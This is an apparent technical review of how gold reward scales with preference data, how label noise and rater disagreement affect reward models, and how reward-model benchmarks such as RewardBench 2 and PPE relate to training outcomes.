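Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how gold reward depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. Its theory treats training as choosing from a list of possible responses. Each response has a gold reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p. The rater compares M pairs of responses, which the developer has to choose without knowing the rewards. The starting policy picks an admissible response without regard to reward, so its average reward is the mean of the reward distribution. The trained policy can use the rater's labels to pick, but its average KL divergence from the starting policy cannot exceed K.

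Aouad and colleagues proved that the trained policy's average gain over the starting policy is at most:

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The logarithms are natural. The gain grows only as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the amount of data, whichever is smaller.

The proof derives the two limits separately. For the KL budget, a standard inequality relating averages to KL divergence shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Best-of-N with a perfect grader comes close to this limit. With N = 16, K is 1.84 and the limit is a gain of 1.92 standard deviations, while the best of 16 normal draws averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. With N = 1,000, the limit is 3.44 and the average is 3.24.

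The limit from the data follows from counting the responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. The labels carry no information about the other responses, so picking one of those does no better than the mean on average. At best, the policy picks the best of the roughly 2pM admissible responses that were compared, and the highest of that many normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean. If p is 1%, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises this limit from 2.3 to 4.2 standard deviations.

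Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to the bound. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, using all M comparisons to rank those responses completely. The policy then draws a random group of up to e^K admissible ones and picks the best. This construction ranks far fewer than 2M responses, but log √M is half of log M, so for large budgets the gain falls short of the bound by a factor of at most about √2.

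The construction also works when the rater makes mistakes that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The policy ranks responses by the share of comparisons each one won. As the number of comparisons grows, the mistakes average out and the gain approaches what correct labels would give.

The KL budget should grow in step with log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one brings no further gain. The theory does not produce the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed, because its proxy score is the exact expected gold reward given the labels, so a higher proxy score always means a higher gold reward on average. The gold reward can fall only if the proxy inaccurately scores responses about which the comparisons provide little information.

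### The test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A small open model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared them in 300 separate pairs per prompt. The researchers trained ten copies of each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, enlarging the training set by adding prompts with all 300 of their comparisons. They evaluated each copy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached at any N.

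For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak reward, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. This suggests that returns to preference data diminish fast. The results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-N with a reweighting of the responses that imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

The exact form of the law is less certain. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0% of the variation, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from √log M. The test favored √log M for the two larger proxies with correct labels. The two laws are hard to tell apart because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a straight line in log M reproduces about 99.8% of the variation in √log M. Their predictions differ more at larger M. Going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add 59% of the gain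 between 600 and 300,000 under √log M, and 74% under log M.

Taken literally, the theory predicts no gain in this test, because the proxy was not trained on any comparison involving the evaluated responses. The gain came from the proxy generalizing to new responses, which the theory represents only loosely, through p. The good fit is therefore better evidence for the formula than for the mechanism. The researchers also used the gold reward to find the peak, which a developer cannot do, and they did not train a policy.

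They then repeated the experiment with noisy labels for the two smaller proxies. The simulated rater now chose with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so it made most of its mistakes on close pairs. Of the 300,000 labels, 33.6% were wrong and stayed wrong throughout training. The √log M trend persisted, explaining 95.1% of the variation for the smallest proxy and 96.3% for the second smallest. For the smallest, plain log M did slightly better, at 95.4%.

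This is a lot of noise. If the true differences between responses are roughly normally distributed, two independent raters who were each wrong this often would agree on only about 58% of pairs, compared with 63% for the researchers and crowdworkers in Bai and colleagues' project.

Noise could lower the whole reward curve without changing its shape, because each fit has its own slope and starting level. Aouad and colleagues plot gold reward with and without noise but do not report how much noise reduces it at equal M.

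Their theory gives some idea of how much a rater's mistakes reduce the gain when the policy has either one comparison or unlimited comparisons. If a policy has only one comparison and follows it, a rater with this error rate provides about half the gain of a perfect one. If mistakes were equally likely on all pairs, the rater would provide only about a third, since 1 − 2 × 0.336 is about 0.33. The loss is smaller here because the rater errs more often on close pairs, where a mistake matters little. With unlimited comparisons, the loss disappears. Between these extremes, the proof's upper limit on the loss is too loose to be useful. At this noise level and with 300,000 comparisons, it is more than a thousand standard deviations. The evidence that noise is tolerable at realistic scale therefore comes from the experiment.

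### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Other researchers have added errors to existing preference datasets. They have no gold reward, so they measure how well the reward model predicts the remaining labels. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. They concluded that performance was unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped.

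With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy. These percentages make the losses look small because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a model's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 95% of it would mean 66.5% accuracy, and the model would keep most of its advantage over guessing. Keeping 78.9% would mean about 55% accuracy, and the model would lose three quarters of that advantage.

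The worst result came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Bai and colleagues' comparisons. As noise increased, the models' predictions also moved more quickly towards 50% on that dataset than on some of the others. Shen, Sharma and Qin suggest that its labels were noisier to begin with. If 20% of the original labels were wrong, for example, flipping 30% at random would leave 38% wrong.

Random label flips, like flipped verdicts from a verifier, weaken the signal without reversing it. If simulated raters prefer one response 90% of the time, flipping 30% of the labels lowers that to 66%. A reward model with enough data still ranks the two responses correctly, but the difference between their scores shrinks from 2.2 to 0.66. Best-of-N depends only on the ranking, so its choice would not change. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the smaller difference has the same effect as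 a penalty more than three times as strong, unless the developer adjusts for it.

Flips also make each label less informative. For pairs that are close to evenly matched, the number of labels needed for a given precision grows as 1/(1 − 2f)², where f is the share of labels flipped. At 30% noise, this factor is 6.25. If it applied throughout, 300,000 noisy comparisons would be about as informative as 48,000 correct ones. Under the √log M law, this would remove about a quarter of the gain between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. This rough estimate suggests that noisy labels do little visible damage in large datasets because the last few hundred thousand comparisons add little anyway.

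Real raters mislabel some pairs of responses more often than others. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) assumes that the chance of a correct label rises with the true difference between the responses. In its example with normally distributed rewards, raters label about 67.5% of pairs correctly. If either the raters' sensitivity or the spread of the rewards doubles, the figure rises to about 78%. A developer can therefore get more accurate labels from the same people by asking them to compare responses that differ more, but obvious comparisons provide little information about how to rank two good responses.

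Ratings with several levels can make training more tolerant of noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used datasets in which raters marked each comparison on a seven-point scale, from significantly worse to significantly better. Their reward model learns thresholds that divide the score differences into the seven levels, instead of reducing each rating to a win or a loss. They then shifted every label by one level, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse a preference. The average score on a standard benchmark for reward models stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for clean labels.

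With 25% of the labels replaced by random ones instead, performance matched the clean baseline, and the model still learned something useful at 50%. Random replacement adds much less noise than flipping labels at similar rates. A random label on a seven-point scale reverses the preference only about three times in seven, so replacing 25% of the labels reverses about 11% of the preferences, and replacing 50% reverses about 21%.

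### Simulated raters who differ from one another

In all these experiments, the errors were deviations from a single set of labels. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, also varied the raters. They built 13 simulated raters from three OpenAI models, using different prompts and examples, and told one to prefer long responses and another to prefer short ones. Each comparison went to one of the 13. They then flipped 25% of the labels to imitate people who contradict themselves.

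The experiment compared policies based on LLaMA 7B, a small open model, trained on 10,000 comparisons from one of three sources: human crowdworkers, the 13 noisy raters, or a single GPT-4 prompt that always gave the same answer to the same comparison. Judges of the same kind as the training raters, but without the added label flips, measured how often each policy's responses beat those of an older OpenAI model. As optimization continued, the win rate rose and then fell with the human labels and the 13 noisy raters, but kept rising with the single GPT-4 rater.

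The noisy simulation differed from the single rater in two ways, variety and random flips, so Dubois and colleagues tested these separately using best-of-N.

| Simulated raters | Labels flipped | Win rate as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | None | Keeps rising |
| 13 varied raters | None | Keeps rising |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 25% | Appears to rise, then fall |
| 13 varied raters | 25% | Rises, then falls most strongly |

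Randomly flipping the raters' labels caused most of the overoptimization, and differences among the raters added to it only when labels were also flipped. Performance fell when 25% or 35% of the labels were flipped, but not when 17.5% were.

This result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' point that independent noise in the scores cannot make the gold reward fall, because a flipped label is not the same as noise in a score. A reward model that learns from a limited number of flipped labels may pick up patterns that arose by chance, such as giving higher scores to some turn of phrase, and apply them to every response that fits. Best-of-N then selects those responses. The result is also compatible with that of Aouad and colleagues, who measured the height of the peak but not what happens beyond it, since noise does less harm if the developer can tell when to stop.

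Less noisy labels may also produce better policies. When people judged the results, the policy trained on the single GPT-4 rater won 50% of comparisons and the one trained on the 13 noisy raters won 43%, about the same as the starting model's 44%. Noise was not the only difference between the two sets of labels, since some of the 13 raters were weaker models. A policy trained on human labels won 55%, even though those labels varied far more than GPT-4's.

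That weakness also limits what the table can show about disagreement. Most of the variety among the 13 raters came from the underlying model, so much of it may reflect differences in competence, and only two raters had opposite tastes by design. More importantly, the pool that trained each varied-rater policy also judged it. A response that pleased 60% of the pool and annoyed the rest would count as a success 60% of the time, and the win rate would not show whether the same raters lost out every time. The experiment measured whether variety makes a reward model easier to exploit, not how well the policy served each rater.

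### What one gold model leaves out

With one gold model, there is a single correct ranking of the responses to each prompt, and every label that departs from it is a mistake. Sun and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. In their account of the Bradley-Terry formula, each response has one true value and labels vary because raters add different personal biases to it, so a rater who wants something else is biased by definition.

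If a third of the labels in a human dataset contradicted the majority, the noisy-label experiment by Aouad and colleagues would apply only to the extent that those labels were mistakes, because differences in values do not average out.

The simulation also cannot detect errors in the gold model, which is a reward model trained to predict human preferences. If the gold model overrates confident or lengthy answers, the simulation counts those answers as good. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out mismatches between labels and what people intend, such as when raters choose a response that only appears to do what they wanted. They also warn that reward models tend to resemble one another. A proxy may therefore imitate another reward model more easily than it could imitate people, and simulations would then underestimate grader error.

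A simulation could compare grader error with disagreement by using two or more gold models with different preferences. Researchers would mix the gold models' labels, train proxies of different sizes on different amounts of data, and score each policy separately with every gold model. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues varied the proxy but used only one gold model. Dubois and colleagues varied the raters but built every reward model from the same base model. As the proxy improved, the policy's shortfall by each gold model's standard would shrink towards zero if grader error were the main limit. It would instead level off at a value that depended on how far apart the gold models were if the main limit were disagreement.

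## Measurements of how far human raters disagree, with others and with themselves

Researchers can observe only how often two raters choose the same response and how often one rater repeats an earlier choice. Most studies of preference data report only the agreement between raters, which falls both when raters hold different views and when individual raters choose inconsistently.

### How often raters agree

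Shen, Sharma and Qin write that early RLHF projects reported agreement of about 76% for summaries and 73% for responses to general instructions. In *DMoERM*, Quan (2024) reports a typical range of 60% to 75%, and 74% agreement between pairs of raters on a mostly Chinese dataset of role-play, chat, writing and question answering. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so 73% is less than halfway between chance and full agreement.

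Experts judging work in their own field agree more often. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a platform where researchers ask scientific questions and vote for the better of two models' answers. For 400 of these comparisons, a second expert with a similar background voted independently and agreed with the first 82% of the time. The rate was 78% in the humanities and social sciences and 87% in healthcare.

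Other recent figures are very different, partly because they measure different things. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five raters agreed on only about 25% of items, but unanimity quickly becomes rarer as more raters are added. If each rater independently picks the more popular of two answers 75% of the time, two raters agree 62.5% of the time and five raters only 24%. In *Play Favorites* (2025), three trained in-house raters all gave the same score 81% of the time. On average, two of them therefore agreed between 81% and 87% of the time, but most responses got similar scores, which makes agreement easier.

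At the high end of agreement, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.967 between the scores that nine people gave to 300 responses. The raters therefore ranked the responses in much the same order overall, but if the responses ranged from useless to excellent, they could still have disagreed on the close comparisons that matter late in training.

Raters can agree closely even when their labels measure the wrong thing. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells the story of a research team that wrote strict rules for rating violence on television. The raters agreed closely, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have accepted.

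### Why agreement is not the noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is the highest accuracy that any predictor can reach against variable labels. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* to show that it can be higher than the agreement between raters. A second rater also makes mistakes and has individual tastes, so a model can do better by always predicting the most common answer to each item. Researchers often mistakenly assume that the ceiling equals agreement. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), for example, is that agreement approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance.

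*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) gives the exact ceiling on accuracy in predicting the label of a randomly chosen rater. The best prediction for each item is its most common label, so the ceiling is the share of raters who would give that label, averaged over items.

When raters choose between two responses, their agreement rate, A, limits where the ceiling can be. Let g be the group's net preference on one comparison, meaning the share choosing the first response minus the share choosing the second. Two raters agree with probability (1 + g²)/2, so the average of g² over all comparisons is 2A − 1. The best predictor is right with probability (1 + |g|)/2. Since |g| is never more than 1, its average is at least the average of g². It is also at most the square root of that average. Therefore:

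A ≤ accuracy of the best predictor ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If raters agree 73% of the time, the ceiling could be anywhere from 73% to 84%. The range is 76% to 86% for the 76% agreement on summaries, and 63% to 75% for the 63% agreement between Bai and colleagues' researchers and crowdworkers.

If two raters agree 73% of the time, the best possible predictor of individual labels could be right as little as 73% or as much as 84% of the time. The figure is 84% if 84% of raters prefer the more popular response in every comparison, and 73% if raters are unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest. A reward model that matches 73% of individual labels may therefore be as accurate as possible or may have eleven percentage points still to gain. Using the majority vote of five raters as the label would raise the best predictor's accuracy to about 97% in the first case and leave it at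 73% in the second.

Collecting several labels per comparison narrows the range, but a small sample tends to overstate the majority's share. Suppose raters are evenly split and three of them label a comparison. At least two will always agree, so the majority's share of the sample averages 75%, although no predictor could be right more than 50% of the time. Inoshita shows the effect on GoEmotions, a dataset in which about 3.4 people labelled each text for emotion. With seven emotion categories, the estimated minimum error rate ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the statistical method. The agreement rate does not have this bias, so the formula above works even with two labels per comparison.

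### Asking the same person again

*Consistency is Key* (2023) argues that researchers can separate the sources of variation in labels by measuring raters' agreement with themselves as well as with others. Its review found that studies of language data very rarely report self-agreement, although the measure is common in medicine.

The calculation uses S, the probability that a rater gives the same answer when asked again. Let d be one rater's net preference on a comparison: the probability of choosing the first response minus the probability of choosing the second. If the rater's errors on the two occasions are independent, the rater repeats the answer with probability (1 + d²)/2. Two different raters agree with probability (1 + g²)/2, where g is the average of d across raters. The average of d² minus g² is the variance of d, so:

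S − A = ½ × variance between raters in their net preference

This variance is averaged over all comparisons. The disagreement between two people then splits into two parts:

1 − A = (1 − S) + (S − A)

Let S be how often a rater agrees with their own earlier judgment, and A how often two raters agree with each other. Then 1 − S is inconsistency, and S − A is stable disagreement. For example, if S is 85% and A is 73%, two raters disagree 27% of the time, with 15 points due to inconsistency and 12 to stable disagreement. The variance between raters is then 0.24.

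These values also allow an estimate of what better labels could achieve. Suppose each rater has a firm preference in every comparison and makes mistakes equally often in all of them. An S of 85% then means a mistake rate of about 8%. Without the mistakes, two raters would agree 83% of the time instead of 73%. A predictor with access to each rater's firm preferences could match 92% of the original labels, which include the mistakes, compared with at most 84% for a predictor without information about who was rating.

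The accuracy of this split depends on the repeated ratings. If raters remember their earlier answers, S is too high and the calculation exaggerates stable disagreement. If they learn something new or change their minds for good reasons, the calculation counts this as inconsistency. The two rates should also come from the same raters and comparisons. An S below A would imply a negative variance, which is impossible, so it is a sign of chance or of a mismatch between the two samples. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, self-agreement was higher than agreement between raters in every dataset except one, which contained many poor-quality Spanish labels.

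Zhao and colleagues measured how often their experts disagreed with each other, and how often they disagreed with their own earlier votes when they judged the same comparisons again at least two weeks later. The last two columns of this table show the split for their figures.

| Field | Agree with another expert | Agree with own earlier vote | Inconsistency (points) | Stable disagreement (points) |
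|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 82% | 94% | 6 | 12 |
| Healthcare | 87% | 91% | 9 | 4 |
| Humanities and social sciences | 78% | 96% | 4 | 18 |
| Engineering | 82% | 93% | 7 | 11 |
| Average | 82% | 94% | 6 | 12 |

On average, stable differences account for two thirds of the disagreement. The experts could also vote for a tie or reject both answers, but this way of dividing the disagreement works for any number of options. With 100 comparisons per field, each figure in the last column has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the true value for healthcare could easily be zero, but the value for the humanities and social sciences could not.

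Experts may disagree consistently because one of them knows of a study that contradicts an answer, rather than because their tastes differ. Zhao and colleagues also reviewed 133 votes from the platform's public users. They judged 74% clearly reasonable and 9% wrong. For the other 17%, they thought the vote was acceptable but that a different vote would have been too.

Ordinary users can be much less consistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people compared responses to their own past ChatGPT queries. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when the original preference was strong and 59% when it was slight. The study counted a switch to "about the same" as a change, which lowers the rate, and the small sample gives a margin of error of at least 11 points.

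The interpretation of older datasets depends heavily on whether raters repeat their own answers 68% or 94% of the time. In Bai and colleagues' project, researchers and crowdworkers disagreed on 37% of comparisons. Raters' inconsistency with themselves would account for 32 of those 37 points at the 68% rate, but only six at the 94% rate.

Raters' inconsistency may also do less harm than its frequency suggests. People in the memory study changed their answers more often when their first preference was slight. A rater who switches between two responses may like them about equally, in which case it matters little which one the policy gives.

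### Ratings that may not express a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on research on opinion surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Later researchers explained that people without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

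Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behavior in two datasets. In PRISM, the dataset of ratings from 75 countries, people scored models' responses during conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers used a text-similarity model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

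These percentages count pairs of items that are similar but not always identical, so they don't measure how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same prompt, but only 65 also had the same response. In the other 70, the person had scored two different responses to one prompt and may have had good reason to prefer one. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold but a pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, the rate was 55%.

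The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged that in four of the pairs, the two prompts differed in harmfulness. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, while its partner asked what personal details the school keeps. A careful rater could score these two prompts more than 15 points apart.

The three pairs they judged equivalent are a better test. Scores differed by at most 15 points in 70.8% of cases, by 16 to 30 points in 12.5%, and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Across all raters, the first version averaged 79.6 and the reworded version 64.7. This suggests that the wording shifted many people's scores in the same direction, an effect that collecting more ratings of either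 version would not remove.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 exact repeats from PRISM, in which the same person had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points. The researchers sorted the cases by what they judged could have caused the change.

| Interpretation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
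| Preference formed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Rating mistake | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% does not mean that most ratings reflect no preference. They acknowledge that they cannot estimate from such a sample how common each category is, and that others might classify borderline cases differently.

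Their interpretation also depended heavily on the subject. They concluded that there was no real preference in all 18 cases involving greetings and other pleasantries, and in seven of the eight factual questions. They never reached that conclusion for the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative and other tasks. The finding is therefore of little help in understanding the contested requests where disagreement matters most. Even the scores for a greeting may have changed for another reason. PRISM participants rated responses as part of a conversation, so the same reply may have seemed better in one conversation than in another.

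A rater's scores can change without changing which response they prefer. Someone in a generous mood may give both responses 20 more points and still rank them in the same order. This would not affect a reward model trained only on comparisons.

For 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms, removing the less consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency goes together with more permissive judgements and so is not neutral noise.

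That conclusion depends on how they measured inconsistency. For each person, they took all the prompts on one theme, such as privacy, and divided the variance of that person's scores by the variance expected for a random set of prompts. They did not repeat prompts, so a person who saw little harm in some privacy prompts and great harm in others would count as inconsistent, even if they would give exactly the same scores again. The filter may therefore have removed people whose view of harm was consistent but different from other people's.

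Some verdicts would probably change however the raters were divided. In simulations with panels of five people, 17 prompts changed verdict when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. Removing raters at random would show how many changes to expect by chance.

The study establishes that individual ratings can be very unstable, and that a developer who never repeats a question will not notice. The instability persisted among people who passed attention checks, and age, politics and personality did little to predict it. The study did not involve training a policy, and it leaves open whether filtering or reweighting raters would improve a reward model.

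### Disagreement with identifiable causes

Other researchers regard much of the variation in labels as legitimate. *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) criticizes the usual practice of minimizing variation on the assumption that every item has one true label. Kraus and Kroll take a position between the two, in which the meaning of disagreement depends on the task. If people are counting how often a name appears in a document, disagreement means someone has made an error. If they are deciding whether a remark is sexist, they must draw on their own experience and beliefs, and the researcher should preserve their differences. Even then, some variation will come from tiredness or unclear instructions.

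*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why raters disagreed in two preference datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of responses, and in HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response separately. In 39% of all MultiPref pairs and 24% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, raters favored different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded why people might have disagreed. The table shows the main causes, and a pair could have more than one.

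| Possible cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| One response refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

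In one case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. In another, the user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described the server in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt. The request was unclear, and both responses were reasonable interpretations of it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences and not mistakes. The causes they found are plausible, but they inferred them from the responses and did not ask the raters to judge the same responses again. A rater who prefers the short answer about necklaces today might prefer the long one next week, and the table would look the same if the dataset were full of such raters.

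In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some people strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other. These pairs are the most likely to involve stable disagreement, because people in the memory study repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones. But about a quarter of the strong preferences in that study also changed.

An unclear rating task can also make people disagree. Quan asked raters to judge half of 200 pairs of creative texts directly. For the other half, the raters first scored five qualities, such as readability and logic. They agreed more on the individual qualities than on the overall preference, perhaps because two people can see the same strengths in a text but weigh them differently. Scoring the qualities first also increased agreement on the overall preference, perhaps because the checklist stopped raters from overlooking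 something.

Making raters pick one response can exaggerate disagreement when several are acceptable. In Chua and colleagues' Malaysian study, one of the three responses was the top choice for only 14 of 107 prompts, yet a majority accepted it for 73. The study gives the date of Malaysia's independence as an example. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia in its wider form dates from 1963. A person's choice between the two answers may depend on which event they have in mind, and they might accept either.

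### Telling the explanations apart

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) says it is hard to tell whether disagreement comes from different opinions, low confidence or careless rating. The researchers used mouse movements to track what raters read. Raters who read less of a response did not disagree more, so skipping text does not seem to be the main cause of disagreement.

Asking raters the same questions again separates random variation from stable differences, but stable differences can have several causes. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the raters, and notes that they can interact. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each person could apply their own meaning consistently. A developer can distinguish these causes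 by changing the task and asking again.

| Why raters disagree | Same question, asked again | After clearer instructions or more information |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness or no real preference | Individual answers change | Little change, unless confusion caused the errors |
| Different interpretations of the task | Individual answers stay the same | Disagreement shrinks |
| Different knowledge | Individual answers stay the same | Disagreement shrinks |
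| Different tastes or values | Individual answers stay the same | Disagreement remains |

This test could settle much of the argument if it were applied to the pairs that Zhang and colleagues studied. If the people who chose the short answer about necklaces kept choosing it, even after learning what the user wanted to know, the disagreement would be a matter of taste. If they switched between answers at random, more labels would solve the problem or show that the choice hardly matters.

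None of these tests detects a mistake that all the raters make, such as the crowdworkers' favoring responses with broken links. The developer would have to check the links or show the raters that they do not work.

When developers cannot ask the same raters again, they can try to estimate the noise statistically. Inoshita assumes that each rater usually gives a meaningful label but sometimes gives a random one, and uses the overlap between raters to estimate how often this happens. Removing this noise lowered the smallest estimate of the minimum error rate on GoEmotions from 26% to 20%. A weakness of the method is that a rater who consistently holds a minority view can look like one who often answers at random.

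Repeating questions avoids that problem and costs little. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, a 5% repeat rate adds 500 ratings and $250. If S is 85%, those 500 repeats would estimate it to within about three percentage points for the whole group. For one person with 20 repeats, the margin would be about 16 points, too wide to decide fairly whether to exclude that person's ratings.

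## Tests of reward models and verifiers, and whether they predict training results

Developers can test a grader before training a policy against it. A benchmark for graders contains prompts with two or more responses each, one of which is the best by some outside standard. The grader's accuracy is the share of prompts for which it gives the best response the highest score.

A grader can be tested against correctness labels or human preference votes. Every miss on correctness labels is the grader's error, but even a perfect predictor would miss some human votes, because voters disagree with each other and with themselves. An accuracy of 70% could therefore be close to the best possible on human votes, while on correctness labels it would leave 30 points to gain.

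### Correctness labels and human votes

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a grader can identify correct responses. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from real conversations with AI models. In five of its six domains, the grader is given one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers checked every mathematics item by hand and used short programs to check whether responses followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u. They used two language models to check factual accuracy and discarded the items on which the models disagreed, roughly 30% of the total for that domain.

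The sixth domain has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good grader should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the differences among the right answers.

In the safety domain of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues excluded requests about subjective matters and requests that were too vague. With this contested material removed, a low score is evidence of grader error, but a high score does not show how a grader handles requests that people disagree about.

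*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which separates labels from people and labels from automatic checks. The first part contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The second part takes questions from five existing tests with automatic checks. Language models wrote 32 responses to each question, and the researchers removed most questions that were very easy or very hard for the model answering them.

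Two of those tests, MATH (competition mathematics) and MBPP-Plus (Python exercises), measure how well a grader can replace a verifier. The grader must choose between one right and one wrong response from the same model, so guessing would score 50%. A pass-or-fail verifier that picked at random when both responses got the same verdict would choose correctly with probability (1 + J)/2, where J is Youden's index. The table uses this formula to convert each accuracy into an equivalent J.

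| Grader (2024) | Accuracy on MATH | Equivalent J | Accuracy on MBPP-Plus | Equivalent J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 86% | 0.72 | 54% | 0.08 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 79% | 0.58 | 68% | 0.36 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 68% | 0.36 | 74% | 0.48 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 73% | 0.46 | 44% | −0.12 |

The reward model that judged mathematics best was barely better than chance at judging code, and another was worse than chance. When reward models were used to pick the best program from a set, many picked worse programs as the set grew. An average score across domains can hide a failure like this in one of them.

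### The best scores

Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, was the best grader in the original RewardBench 2 results, scoring 84.1%. Its weakest domain was precise instructions, at 66.3%. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, tested newer models on both benchmarks. They split each RewardBench 2 item into three pairs, which makes the task easier, and left out the questions with several right answers.

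| Grader | RewardBench 2, in pairs | PPE human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 85.3% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.9% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.1% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.0% | 62.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 93.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 93.4% | 66.6% |

GPT-5's 93.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 69.8% were the highest scores in this comparison, which predates the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-5's 93.4% accuracy on pairs means it got all three pairs right for between 80% of prompts, if each error fell on a different prompt, and 93%, if the errors fell on the same prompts.

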